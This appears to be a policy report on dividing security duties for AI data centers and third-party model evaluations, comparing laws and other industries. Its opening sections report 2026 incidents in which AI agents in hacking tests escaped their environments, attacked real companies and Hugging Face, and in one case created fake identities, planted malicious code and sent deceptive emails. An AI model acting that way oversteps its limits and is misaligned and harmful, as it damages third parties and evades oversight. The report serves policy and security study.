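Irregular ran the test environment, while Anthropic supplied the model and wrote the prompt, which told the model that it had no internet access. Anthropic attributed the mismatch between the prompt and the environment to a "misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner" and elsewhere called it a misconfiguration. The first explanation implies that the companies had different ideas of what they had agreed, and the second that one of them set up the network wrongly. OpenAI (2026), whose models attacked a real website in the same kind of test, described only a misconfiguration.

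Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* supports both descriptions. It attributes the incidents to internet access that was "unintentionally made available", but also explains that some tests need a controlled connection to be realistic. Its remedies include a clearer process for agreeing each test's setup with customers, "to prevent future misunderstandings". Each side probably had some reason to think the other had checked the connection. Anthropic acknowledged that either company could have caught the error by testing the connections beforehand or reading the logs more carefully.

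Irregular sometimes had only 48 to 72 hours to complete thousands of runs, and it says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. Those figures help explain why nobody noticed the attacks among so much other simulated hacking, but not why nobody checked the internet connection, which would have taken far less work.

The companies also learned about the problem indirectly. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed a different incident, in which its models had escaped from its own test environment. That prompted Anthropic to review its records, and on July 27 it notified Irregular. Two days later Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had been affected too. Meta also learned of its case from Irregular, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*. Irregular controlled the environment that all of these developers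 used, but Anthropic, a customer, found the flaw.

Google's Gemini had entered three real companies' systems in May, also in a test run by Irregular. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Irregular informed the affected developers in late July, but the public learned of Google's case only in September, from the Wall Street Journal. Google saw no need to announce the incident, arguing that its safety checks had worked because Gemini stopped each time before doing further damage. Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* reports that Google did make sure the three companies knew.

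In early August, Irregular declined to tell reporters whether the problem had affected other clients (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). It later explained that it had waited so its customers could make their own disclosures first. That is normal in a confidential business relationship, and the direct victims apparently did receive warnings. But other companies that buy or regulate such tests had to wait for each developer to decide whether to announce its own case.

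In a separate incident, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools, as real attackers would. It listed the simulated networks the agents could attack but did not tell them what they were allowed to do on the open internet. According to OpenAI, AISI identified 19 events outside the scope of the test, two of them involving an OpenAI model. Martin reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented online identities, planted malicious code in a real software project and sent deceptive emails to the project's developers.

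AISI designed the test, ran the network and set the limits, so it clearly had the duty to contain the agents. It noticed unusual data transfers on July 28, three days after the test began, and contained the activity within about an hour. Irregular's faulty environment, by contrast, had gone unnoticed for months. AISI's monitoring of its network traffic probably mattered more than the clear division of duties, though a clear division makes it more likely that someone is watching. AISI did not tell OpenAI, whose model had been using real outside accounts, until August 3.

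OpenAI, like Capital One, had both control of its systems and the duty to secure them, yet it failed to prevent the incident it disclosed on July 21. Its agents used a previously unknown software flaw to escape a test environment that OpenAI had set up, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Hugging Face recovered records of roughly 17,600 actions by the agents. OpenAI's later report on the attack described gaps in its monitoring and missed warning signs, according to IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026).

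Developers have since given their testers more specific tasks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment, and that its earlier security work had missed "third-party evaluations above all". Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models. It restarted them after asking every organization that tests such models with reduced safeguards to accept a set of practices:

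- The test environment has no internet access by default, and someone verifies this before each evaluation.
- The prompt states which systems the model may attack and which it may not.
- A monitor watches the model's actions during the test, alerts a person and ends the run if the model goes out of bounds.

These practices would probably have prevented most of the Irregular incidents. But the first one doesn't specify whether the tester can verify its own network or whether Anthropic also has to check it. If Anthropic receives only a promise, it is in the same position as a developer that relies on a cloud provider's paperwork. SC Media adds that a customer may not be able to find out later whether its tests used a faulty setup, because testing contracts usually cover the job and not the systems the tester uses.

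On October 16, 2026, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test such agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* says the agencies want companies to plan for agents that will often find and exploit mistakes in their environment. The practices also define a new kind of incident, in which an agent takes significant actions nobody told it to take and breaks through limits set by "the operator". In a test like Irregular's, the developer runs the model and the tester runs the network, so either could claim the other was the operator.

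Irregular's mistake in the agent incidents probably didn't expose the weights of any model. Anthropic now wants the test environment to connect only to the model's interface, which suggests that the weights normally stay on the developer's servers or its cloud provider's. A similar mistake by a cloud provider, whose machines hold the weights, could be much worse.

### Who paid for the failures?

The table compares the cases. For the agent incidents it gives the party that ran the test environment as the one in control.

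| Case | Who controlled what failed | Who had the duty | Known fines and settlements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital One, 2019 | Capital One; Amazon for the metadata service | Capital One | Capital One: $80 million penalty, $190 million settlement |
| Bare-metal firmware, 2019 | IBM | IBM in general, but nobody for this task | None |
| Microsoft email, 2023 | Microsoft | Microsoft | No fine |
| Colocation portals, reported 2023 | GDS and ST Telemedia | The two companies for the portals, customers for their servers | None |
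| Snowflake, 2024 | Customers for passwords, Snowflake for login rules | Customers | AT&T: $177 million settlement that also covers another leak |
| Defense clouds, 2025 | Microsoft | Microsoft and its escorts | No fine |
| Tests run by Irregular, 2026 | Irregular | Irregular and the developers | None |
| AISI test, 2026 | AISI | AISI | None |
| Hugging Face attack, 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI | None |

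Capital One is the only company in the table that paid a regulator's penalty, and it was the customer, not the cloud provider. Its failure was not obviously worse than Microsoft's, but the OCC already supervised the bank and had enforceable security guidelines, whereas the panel that examined Microsoft could only give advice.

The Defense Department got Microsoft to change its conduct without a fine because the department was a large customer that could switch providers and write its own rules for suppliers. A frontier developer has some of the same bargaining power over its cloud provider, though less when computing is scarce. It has almost none over a data-center landlord with which it has no contract.

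## Whom do current laws and standards hold responsible?

Unlike Capital One, most companies in an AI data center have no regulator that checks how they protect the data they hold. Several newer laws create security duties, but for different purposes. AI laws, written to prevent disasters caused by models, bind developers. Cybersecurity laws, written to keep banks, hospitals and power grids running, bind cloud providers and facility operators. Export permissions and leases of government land mostly bind the company that applies for them.

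### Laws that bind the developer

The broadest duty on developers is in Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which applies to companies that put the most capable general-purpose models, known as models "with systemic risk", on the European market. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. The company must "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and for "the physical infrastructure of the model", according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The duty took effect on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine companies for breaches a year later. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

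The Act does not define a model's physical infrastructure. Recital 115, part of the explanatory text that precedes the articles, extends the protection over the model's whole life "if appropriate" and lists servers and physical access controls among the means of protection. The natural reading is that the duty covers any building where the model runs, including a rented one.

Article 55 applies based on where the developer sells the model, wherever the machines are. If OpenAI offers Europeans a model that runs at Abilene, its duty covers buildings in Texas that it does not own, lease or operate. The Commission could fine OpenAI over a broken lock that only Crusoe can repair, while Article 55 gives Crusoe, Oracle and the joint venture no matching duty. The developer can choose its host and demand better locks in the contract, which is one defense of this arrangement, but the host has to agree.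 CoreWeave promised OpenAI that it would obey the laws that apply to its own services, but that promise does not cover Article 55, which applies to OpenAI.

Developers can show that they comply by following the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), part of a voluntary code that independent experts drafted for the Commission. (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI.) OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the full code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Several of the listed security measures depend on whoever hosts the model:

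- The developer keeps a register of every device and location that stores unreleased weights.
- Only "required personnel" may enter the data centers, and someone regularly inspects the sites for unauthorized people or devices.
- The developer checks the backgrounds of employees and contractors who have access to the weights or might reasonably obtain it.
- The developer uses confidential computing "as appropriate".

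A developer that owns its building can do all of this itself. In a leased building, the owner's guards control the entrance, and the main text of OpenAI's agreement with CoreWeave contains no right to send in inspectors. The register also depends on the host's records, because the developer may not know what happened to a failed drive or where the provider keeps its backups.

The background checks raise the same question that divided Anthropic and its critics, which is whether a cloud provider's staff are covered. A cloud provider's technician "might reasonably obtain" access to the weights, so "contractors" could include that technician. But the measure is meant to stop insiders who seek "work-related access with the Signatory", which suggests that it covers only people working for the developer. Developers will probably prefer this narrower reading, since they can't easily investigate another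 company's employees.

A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but it must justify the change in the Model Report it gives to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. A developer could therefore offer its host's SOC 2 report instead of inspecting the building. This would be a poor substitute if the auditor had left out the landlord's controls, but the AI Office would see the developer's reasoning.

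The AI Office might not see the underlying evidence. Signatories must include available reports from independent security reviewers, but only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. Under terms like those between CoreWeave and OpenAI, the AI Office would see test results only if it knew they existed and demanded them.

The Code also commits signatories to allocate responsibility, but only within their own organizations. They assign duties to their boards, executives, operating teams and auditors, and no measure covers how duties are divided with a cloud provider or landlord. Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed as developers of their own models, so their signatures do not commit them to protect Claude when it runs on their machines.

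California's law is less demanding. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations and whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that covers "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by insiders or outsiders. SB 53 sets no minimum level of security, so the protection it requires depends on the developer's own framework. It defines a model weight but not "unreleased", which most likely refers to weights that the developer has not published.

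SB 53 does not require SpaceX to protect Claude's weights, although SpaceX owns and operates the Colossus machines that hold them. SpaceX presumably counts as a large frontier developer because of Grok, but its framework has to cover only its own models, and Claude has to be covered by Anthropic's.

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. A theft of weights counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury", so a developer could lose its best model through a lapse in a data-center owner's physical security and have no duty under that heading to report it. Hosts have no reporting duty. Members of the public, presumably including data-center guards, may send reports, but the law's whistleblower provisions restrict only developers, so a guard punished by another employer for reporting would have to rely on other laws.

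New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. Like that law, it applies to large frontier developers, but it gives them 72 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has happened. If the intruder came in through the host's systems, that start time could depend on how quickly the host reports the break-in.

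Congress has not passed a law replacing these state rules. The attempts to override them so far are an executive order and several proposals, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The main bill in the House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act, also covers only developers. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that it would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed letting stronger state laws stand.

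Either version would probably leave states free to regulate the security of data-center buildings, since the ban concerns developers. California's SB 53 similarly blocks cities and counties from making their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, but the ban does not mention hosts. A county could presumably still attach security conditions to a data center's building permit.

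### Laws that bind the host

The EU's main cybersecurity law, the NIS2 directive, covers the companies that Article 55 leaves out. It lists cloud providers and "data centre service providers" separately. Its definition of a data centre service includes the building that houses the equipment, along with "power distribution and environmental control", so a colocation company has its own duties even if it never touches a customer's server. Regulated companies must protect their computer systems and "the physical environment of those systems". They must warn the national authority within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and send a fuller notice within 72 hours. For the largest companies, fines can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

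EU countries had until October 2024 to write NIS2 into their own laws, and many were late. Germany's law, for example, took effect only in December 2025.

Under NIS2, regulated companies must also manage the security of their relationships with "direct suppliers or service providers". A cloud provider must therefore consider its landlord, but a company that rents from the cloud provider has no express duty to examine the landlord. These duties follow the same links as the contracts, but a regulator can inspect a company on either side of each link.

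Owning a data center doesn't by itself make a company a "data centre service provider" under NIS2. Ionic Digital's lease to Nscale in Texas seems to leave the tenant running the building while the owner collects rent. Under a similar deal in Europe, the duties would probably fall on the tenant, which makes sense because the tenant controls the site. A harder case is a data center that a company owns and operates for its own purposes, which the directive's recitals exclude from the definition. A developer that built a European campus only to train its own models might therefore escape the data-center rules, unless another part of its business brought it under NIS2. The directive also sets no special protection for model weights.

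The UK's 2018 rules apply to cloud providers, and the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would add data centers, including those that serve only their owner's business. The threshold is 1 megawatt of computing equipment for sites that serve customers and 10 megawatts for in-house sites. Any frontier site would be far above both. Operators would have to report serious incidents to the regulator and notify customers likely to be harmed.

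Customer notification would have mattered in the colocation thefts described earlier. But most of the bill's duties depend on further regulations, so British data centers do not have to meet them yet.

Singapore's parliament amended the Cybersecurity Act in 2024 to create duties for major cloud providers and data-center operators, including reporting incidents and meeting official security standards. Singapore brought other parts of the amendment into force in October 2025 but held back these duties.

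The part that did take effect covers essential services, such as banking or electricity, that run on someone else's computers. The company providing the service remains responsible for the cybersecurity of those computers. It must get legally binding commitments from their owner, for example to supply information and meet security standards. If it fails to do so, even because the owner refused, the government can order it to stop using the system. AI development is not on Singapore's list of essential services, so a developer renting servers there has no such duty.

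The EU goes further still in finance, where its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers and other financial firms. These firms remain responsible for the technology they outsource. For important functions, their contracts must give them and their regulators the right to enter and inspect the premises of suppliers and of any subcontractors that support those functions. The public part of OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave does not include these rights.

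DORA also lets European financial regulators supervise the suppliers on which the industry depends most. Their first list, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle and two colocation companies, Equinix and InterXion (Digital Realty's European arm). The regulators can inspect these suppliers, make recommendations and impose daily penalties on those that withhold information. They cannot directly force a supplier to follow a recommendation, but as a last resort national authorities can make banks stop using that supplier.

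Equinix's place on the DORA list shows that a government can supervise a data-center landlord directly without treating it as a cloud company. But Equinix is on the list because banks rent space from it. DORA doesn't cover a landlord whose only tenant is training an AI model, even if the equipment in its building is worth more than everything in a typical bank's data center.

The United States has no general federal equivalent of NIS2. No law described so far requires Crusoe or the joint venture to protect what OpenAI stores at Abilene. Their duties depend mainly on their contracts, and also on ordinary negligence and trade-secret law, which a court would apply only after a loss.

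### Rules that connect customers and hosts

Australia has a rule for cases where a host doesn't know how sensitive its customer's data is. The Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 regulates the operators of important assets such as power stations, ports and hospitals. If an operator learns that an outside company is commercially storing or processing its "business critical data", it must take reasonable steps to tell that company so as soon as practicable. A data host that serves these operators must itself report cyber incidents, within 12 hours for the most serious, and keep a program for managing risks from hackers, its own staff, suppliers and physical intruders.

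This notice takes little effort to give, and a host that has received it from a customer cannot claim that it thought it was storing ordinary office files. However, the rule does not require the host to notify its own landlord.

Model weights also don't fit the Act's categories well. Business critical data includes personal information about at least 20,000 people and research related to a critical infrastructure asset. Weights are usually neither, and an AI company is not automatically the operator of such an asset. A host in Sydney could hold a frontier model without anyone having to notify the host, unless the same customer also had regulated data there.

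US export rules come closer to covering a whole site, though only abroad. In September 2024 the Commerce Department opened its validated end-user program to data centers. A foreign data center that passes a security review can receive controlled chips without a new license for each shipment. The applicant must disclose its owners and customers, explain its physical security and computer defenses, identify its network suppliers, and accept visits by US officials. The approval binds the company that receives the chips. Officials examine that company's customers, but a developer that rents computing there takes on no security duty of its own.

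The program's status is now unclear. In January 2025 the department replaced it with a more detailed version in its AI Diffusion Rule, which also restricted exports of the most advanced unpublished model weights. In May the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. The large approvals for the Persian Gulf states came through individual licenses.

US licenses to export AI chips have gone to companies with different degrees of control over the data centers that house them. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had received licenses to send more advanced Nvidia chips to the United Arab Emirates. It also announced that it would add 200 megawatts of computing capacity there through Khazna, a data-center company belonging to the Emirati technology group G42. Microsoft would therefore have to use a contract to bind Khazna to any license conditions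 on guards or visitors. In the same month, the Commerce Department approved sales to G42 itself and to Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, of the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. It attached security and reporting requirements but did not publish the detailed terms. G42 has a simpler task than Microsoft because it can order Khazna, its subsidiary, to comply.

Under US export regulations, the exporter normally holds the license and is responsible for all of its conditions, except those the government directs at another party to the deal. The government can therefore name a single licensee and still place a separate duty on another company, such as the one that runs the data-center building. Outsiders can't tell how often it has done so in the Gulf.

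The government can also impose security duties as a landlord, by writing them into leases on federal land. In July 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to make federal sites available for data centers, and the Energy Department chose four: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. The Air Force has also offered land on its bases. Private companies would build and run the data centers under long leases, which the government could end if a tenant broke the security terms.

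Whom the lease terms bind depends on who signs. If a project like Abilene moved to federal land, the joint venture would probably sign the lease, with Oracle as its tenant and OpenAI as Oracle's customer. The government could enforce the terms against the joint venture, but it would need flow-down clauses to bind Oracle and OpenAI. President Biden's January 2025 order on leasing federal land for frontier AI data centers called for security terms, but President Trump revoked it in July. Security duties on these sites now depend on what each agency negotiates. The leases give the government no authority over data centers on private land, which are far more numerous.

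### Standards that companies may follow

A technical standard is not binding by itself, but a regulator can adopt it, a customer can put it in a contract, and a judge can use it to decide what was reasonable. The most important candidate for such a standard for AI data centers in the United States is a draft by Guo and Tomlinson that NIST published in July 2026. It was still a draft when the comment period closed on September 25. Guo and Tomlinson write that established standards specifically for AI data center security are lacking.

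The paper on the "Trust Dilemma" described earlier sets out what users, model owners and operators each need, but it does not divide security duties among them. It recommends confidential computing and constant checks on every user and device without specifying who should pay for the protection or be held responsible if it fails.

Their three parties are also hard to match to real companies. At Abilene, the model owner is OpenAI and the users are its customers, but the "operator" could be Oracle, which runs the computers, or Crusoe, which runs the buildings. Oracle fits better because the draft covers only the computing environment. NIST's separate project on buildings, power and cooling will also cover the site perimeter, the supply chain and operating personnel. That is a reasonable way to divide technical work, but the draft gives the facility owner hardly any guidance, because most of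 the excluded parts are the owner's responsibility.

In *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the law firm Wiley Rein concludes that the draft presents security as a responsibility shared by operators, users and model owners but emphasizes the operators' obligations. The wording supports this, though some of the emphasis may be accidental, because Guo and Tomlinson often write that "the AI data center" should do something, as if the whole site were one organization. For instance, they write that data centers hosting a model must try to detect customers who copy its abilities by sending it huge numbers of questions, and that a human should approve a model before it goes into service. Both are the developer's jobs in a bare-metal arrangement, where the provider doesn't see the questions customers send.

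NIST's advice often becomes compulsory later. Wiley Rein points out that federal procurement rules have turned earlier NIST publications into requirements for contractors, and expects that the same could happen to this draft. If an agency copied the operator's duties into a contract without defining "operator", the cloud provider and the landlord could each argue that the word meant the other.

ETSI, a European standards body whose members include telecom and technology companies, has already published a specification, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (2026). ETSI wrote it for the designers of AI computing platforms, so its requirements describe what a platform must be able to do, not which company must do it. It divides the platform into hardware, basic software such as the operating system, and the software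 that AI applications use, with no layer for the building.

Some of ETSI's requirements would help when several companies share security duties. The platform must check its own software at start-up and prevent one customer from reading another's content. ETSI also recommends, but does not require, that each customer manage its own encryption keys, which would move control of the weights toward the developer. Other requirements fit rented machines badly. ETSI bans remote access by any account with full control of the system, but a developer renting bare-metal servers normally needs such access and works remotely.

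The specification recommends monitoring the chips' temperature and power, which is the closest it comes to covering the cooling plant. If the chips overheat, the platform should slow them down or move the work elsewhere. The specification assigns no role to the cooling system's owner, who could prevent the overheating.

*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, deliberately leaves out the question of how to divide security duties. It compares AI training sites with widely used standards, including SOC 2, ISO 27001 and several from NIST. It concludes that those standards work well in the environments they were designed for, but that none was designed for training frontier models. For example, they don't treat model weights and checkpoints as special assets, and they rely on inspecting network traffic where an AI cluster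 has no place to do it.

The foundation analyzes only data centers with one owner and one tenant, and acknowledges that other ownership models make the problem much more complicated. xAI's first site in Memphis fitted that description when only Grok ran there, but neither of the chains described at the start fits it now. The simplification is defensible in a first attempt because it separates technical gaps from contractual ones. However, readers at leased sites have to work out who should act on each recommendation.

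The recommendations would often fall to different companies. The foundation wants operators to treat the management plane as "Tier-0", the most sensitive class of system, because an intruder there can spread through the whole cluster. At Abilene that is presumably Oracle's job. The foundation also wants strong access controls on stored checkpoints, which OpenAI and Oracle would have to set up together. It warns that the most capable states might attack the power and cooling controls or pick up signals that leak from the equipment through the walls. Crusoe would have to deal with much of that, though another company would probably pay for it.

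In the table, a "host" is any company that provides the machines or the building. The voluntary documents at the bottom are binding only if a contract or regulator adopts them.

| Rule or standard | Party it binds | Position at the end of 2026 | Party or layer left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, and its Code of Practice | Developer | Act in force; Code voluntary | Hosts, although the duty covers their sites |
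| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | In force | Hosts |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Starts January 1, 2027 | Hosts |
| EU's NIS2 directive | Cloud providers and data-center operators | In force, with some national laws late | Data centers for the owner's own use; no specific rule for weights |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Data-center operators, besides the cloud providers already covered | Main duties await regulations | Developers that only rent computing |
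| Singapore's amended Cybersecurity Act | Essential services; major cloud and data-center operators | Essential-service part in force; the other part held back in 2025 | Developers |
| EU's DORA | Financial firms and their 19 designated suppliers | In force | Hosts without financial customers |
| Australia's critical-infrastructure act | Operators of critical assets and the hosts of their data | In force | Most model weights; the host's landlord |
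| US export permissions | Exporter or foreign data center, plus any party named in a condition | Case by case | Sites in the United States; usually the developer |
| Leases of US federal land | Company that signs the lease | Site by site | Subtenants and customers, unless terms flow down |
| NIST's draft SP 800-239 | Nobody; mostly addresses operators | Draft | Building, power, cooling, supply chain and personnel |
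| ETSI TS 104 033 | Nobody; addresses platform designers | Published | Building, power and cooling |
| Foundation for American Innovation's analysis | Nobody; addresses single-owner sites | Published | Sites with several owners or tenants |

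## How do airports, ports and defense contractors divide security duties?

The laws that apply to AI data centers mostly bind only one of the companies involved. Regulators in older industries have more experience with sites and computer systems that several companies control. Airlines, cargo firms and caterers work behind the same airport fence, and a defense contractor may keep military drawings on another firm's server. In each industry, at least one company needs approval to operate or win work, and a document records which company is responsible for each security task. The industries differ in whether a regulator reads that document and which company the regulator punishes when a task goes undone.

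### Airports: one company for each area

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) enforces the rules for American airports, which are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Airport Security* (2002). A commercial airport cannot operate without a written security program that its operator has signed and TSA has approved. The operator is therefore responsible for security across the whole site by default, but it can hand over some duties in two ways.

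The first is an exclusive area agreement with an airline. The airline takes over certain security measures, such as controlling the gates, in an area that only it uses. The agreement must include a map showing every access point, a description of the measures, and a procedure for telling the airport immediately when something changes. TSA approves it as an amendment to the airport's security program, so the regulator can see all these agreements at the airport in one place. Two airlines may not share responsibility for the same area. The airline has its own TSA security program, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Exclusive area agreement* (2002) separately requires it to carry out the agreement, so TSA can act against the airline directly.

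The airport operator can give security duties to other companies through an airport tenant security program. Federal regulations define an airport tenant as anyone with an agreement to do business on airport property, apart from airlines that have their own security programs. TSA may know little about such a company, so it must first find the tenant "able and willing" to do the work. The agreement must set out how the airport will audit the tenant, what fines the tenant could face and when the airport would end the arrangement. The tenant must also accept TSA inspections, and it can't take over security for the passenger terminal or the airport's law-enforcement duties.

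If a tenant, its employee or its guest then breaks a rule, the airport operator is not in violation, provided it can show that it took every step in its own program to make the tenant comply. An airport that signs the agreement and stops checking loses this protection. The rules give airports no such protection under an exclusive area agreement. *Security Regulatory Compliance at Tenant Facilities* (Zoufal, Bender and colleagues, 2021), a study funded by the Federal Aviation Administration, found it unclear whether TSA could penalize an airport for failing to supervise an airline, and advises airports to keep checking.

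Airports make moderate use of exclusive area agreements, mostly for cargo operations. But Zoufal and colleagues found no tenant security program that TSA had approved, though two airports were seeking approval. Many operators had avoided both arrangements because they thought TSA's approval would be hard to get. They relied instead on leases and local airport rules, which often make a tenant pay any fine the airport receives because of the tenant's conduct. Airports that expected TSA to take action against the tenant first tended to choose these informal arrangements, while airports that expected to be penalized themselves often chose federally approved agreements. So TSA's enforcement habits influenced how clearly the parties wrote down their duties.

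Tenant programs are probably also missing because few tenants could run one. Shoemaker, Pellerin and colleagues (2024), in *Security at Tenant and Third-Party Controlled Facilities at Airports*, found that most tenants have no dedicated security staff, although most airports make them responsible for security in their own facilities. By contrast, Zoufal and colleagues report that large companies with complex operations strongly prefer to control their own security, and that some want to keep their processes confidential even from the airport. An AI developer renting data-center space would probably want the same control and confidentiality.

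The rule of one company per area has proved flexible. At one airport, four airlines share a terminal, and TSA let them take turns holding the responsibility, a year at a time. Another airport divided duties by activity because a tenant worked in areas it did not always occupy. The tenant's extra security duties applied only while an operation was under way.

Airport operators must also keep their security programs current. An operator must tell TSA within six hours of discovering a change to the staffing, layout or measures in its program, unless the program sets a different deadline. It must also describe its interim protection, which must be acceptable to TSA. If the change will last 60 days or more, the operator must propose a formal amendment. A 15-year data-center lease could easily become outdated as the building changes, without anyone having to report it.

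These arrangements do not guarantee that the security works. *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, describes airport workers who used their access to smuggle weapons and drugs into restricted areas and onto planes. Clearly dividing duties between two companies does little to stop someone with a valid badge from either one. GAO also found that between 2009 and 2015, TSA made joint vulnerability assessments, its most thorough kind of review, at only about a fifth of the country's roughly 440 commercial airports.

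The fines are small too. An older edition of TSA's *Enforcement Sanction Guidance Policy* sets maximums of $37,377 per violation for an airline and $14,950 for an airport operator. TSA adjusts these amounts for inflation. At the initial rate of Anthropic's payments to SpaceX, $14,950 would cover about half a minute of rent. TSA's power to withhold approval probably matters more to an airport than the fines.

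Airports can divide security duties on a map because each airline or cargo company mostly occupies its own space. An AI data center could do the same for its fences, doors and cages. But at Abilene, Oracle's servers and OpenAI's model weights are in the same rack, and the cooling system that Crusoe runs reaches the chips. The management plane can't be marked off on a floor plan either, because an administrator may be able to use it from another city.

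### Ports: a signed agreement for the ship's visit

Each American port terminal that handles large commercial ships needs a security plan approved by the Coast Guard. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Maritime Security* makes the "owner or operator" responsible for following the plan, but does not specify which when they are different companies. Where a public port authority owns the land and leases out the terminals, the terminal's operator usually submits the plan. The operator must name a security officer, who may assign tasks to others but "retains the responsibility for these duties".

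A ship and the terminal where it docks each have a security plan. The two sides can record how they will divide security tasks in a Declaration of Security, which the terminal's security officer signs with the ship's master or security officer. The standard international form lists tasks such as controlling access to the ship, watching the berth and handling cargo. Beside each task, the two officers initial a column to show whether the ship or the terminal will do it.

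Where the declaration is required, the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) prohibits passengers from boarding or leaving and cargo from moving until both sides have signed it and put it into effect. At the lowest of the Coast Guard's three threat levels, only cruise ships and crewed ships carrying certain dangerous cargoes in bulk need a declaration. At the higher levels, most crewed ships covered by the security rules need one.

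A terminal that often receives the same ship may sign a continuing declaration that covers multiple visits. It lasts at most 90 days at the lowest threat level and 30 days at the middle one. It becomes void if the threat rises above the level it was written for, so the parties have to discuss the division of duties again when a mistake would be most dangerous. The Coast Guard doesn't approve each declaration, but it can require one for any visit. Terminals must keep copies so inspectors can check what the parties agreed.

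Audits have examined the Coast Guard's oversight of terminals more closely than the declarations. GAO's *Maritime Security* (2008) found that inspectors had identified deficiencies in about a third of their facility inspections, and that the Coast Guard had not evaluated how well its inspection program worked. Professional Mariner's *GAO finds gaps in Coast Guard’s cybersecurity strategy* reports that GAO later found the Coast Guard could not readily get complete information on the cybersecurity results of its inspections. These audits don't show how often the officers do the tasks they initial, but a signed form can still help because the ship and the terminal each have a reason to read it even if no inspector does.

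A ship's visit usually lasts hours or days, and people can see its cargo. An AI developer stays for years and can move its weights into the building over a network at any time, so there is no obvious equivalent to the start of cargo handling. The declaration also has only two parties, so if OpenAI and Oracle signed one for Abilene, it would not bind Crusoe or the joint venture that owns the buildings.

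### Chemical plants: one facility or several?

From 2007 to 2023, the US Department of Homeland Security's Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards regulated plants that held dangerous amounts of chemicals a terrorist might steal or release. A plant reported its chemicals to the department, and if the department judged it high-risk, the owner or operator had to write a security plan for the department to approve and inspect.

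Many chemical companies share sites. One firm may own the land, the fence and the steam supply while others run separate plants inside. The rule's definition of a facility let the department treat several owners or operators within a common infrastructure or a single fenced area as "a single chemical facility or multiple chemical facilities depending on the circumstances".

If the department treats the site as one facility, there is one plan and one gate, but the companies have to agree on who writes the plan and who pays when one of them violates it. If it treats the site as several facilities, each company answers for its own plant, but there may be no one responsible for the shared fence. The definition gave no test for choosing between the two, so the department could fit its decision to the site, but that decision was hard to predict.

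The main public audits looked at whether plants followed their plans rather than at how the department divided these duties. In 2015 GAO found that 34 of the 69 plants inspected by then had not fully complied with their approved plans. Those plants could have fallen short even if duties had been divided perfectly on paper.

Congress let the program's legal authority expire in July 2023. The department could then no longer enforce the plans it had approved, inspect a plant without permission or check workers' names against the terrorist watchlist. Plants could keep their guards and fences, and many presumably did, but a company could no longer rely on the government to make its neighbor comply.

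The chemical rule is the closest match to a campus like Abilene, where several companies share land and power behind one perimeter, but it would be a poor guide to who controls the computers. A chemical thief has to get inside the fence, while the cloud provider's administrators and the developer's engineers may work on the computers without ever visiting the site. The rule also started from how much of a chemical a plant possessed, and companies on a data-center campus could argue about which of them possesses weights that are stored on one firm's drives and encrypted with another firm's key.

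### Nuclear plants: the owners are licensed too

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the possession of a reactor as well as its operation. Several electric utilities often share ownership of a plant that one company runs. The license names them all, typically allowing the operator to possess, use and operate the plant and the other owners only to possess it. The operator is responsible for security, but an owner can't sell its share or transfer control of its license without the NRC's written consent. CoreWeave tried to get similar protection by defining an acceptable landlord in its lease, but a tenant can't investigate a buyer the way a government can.

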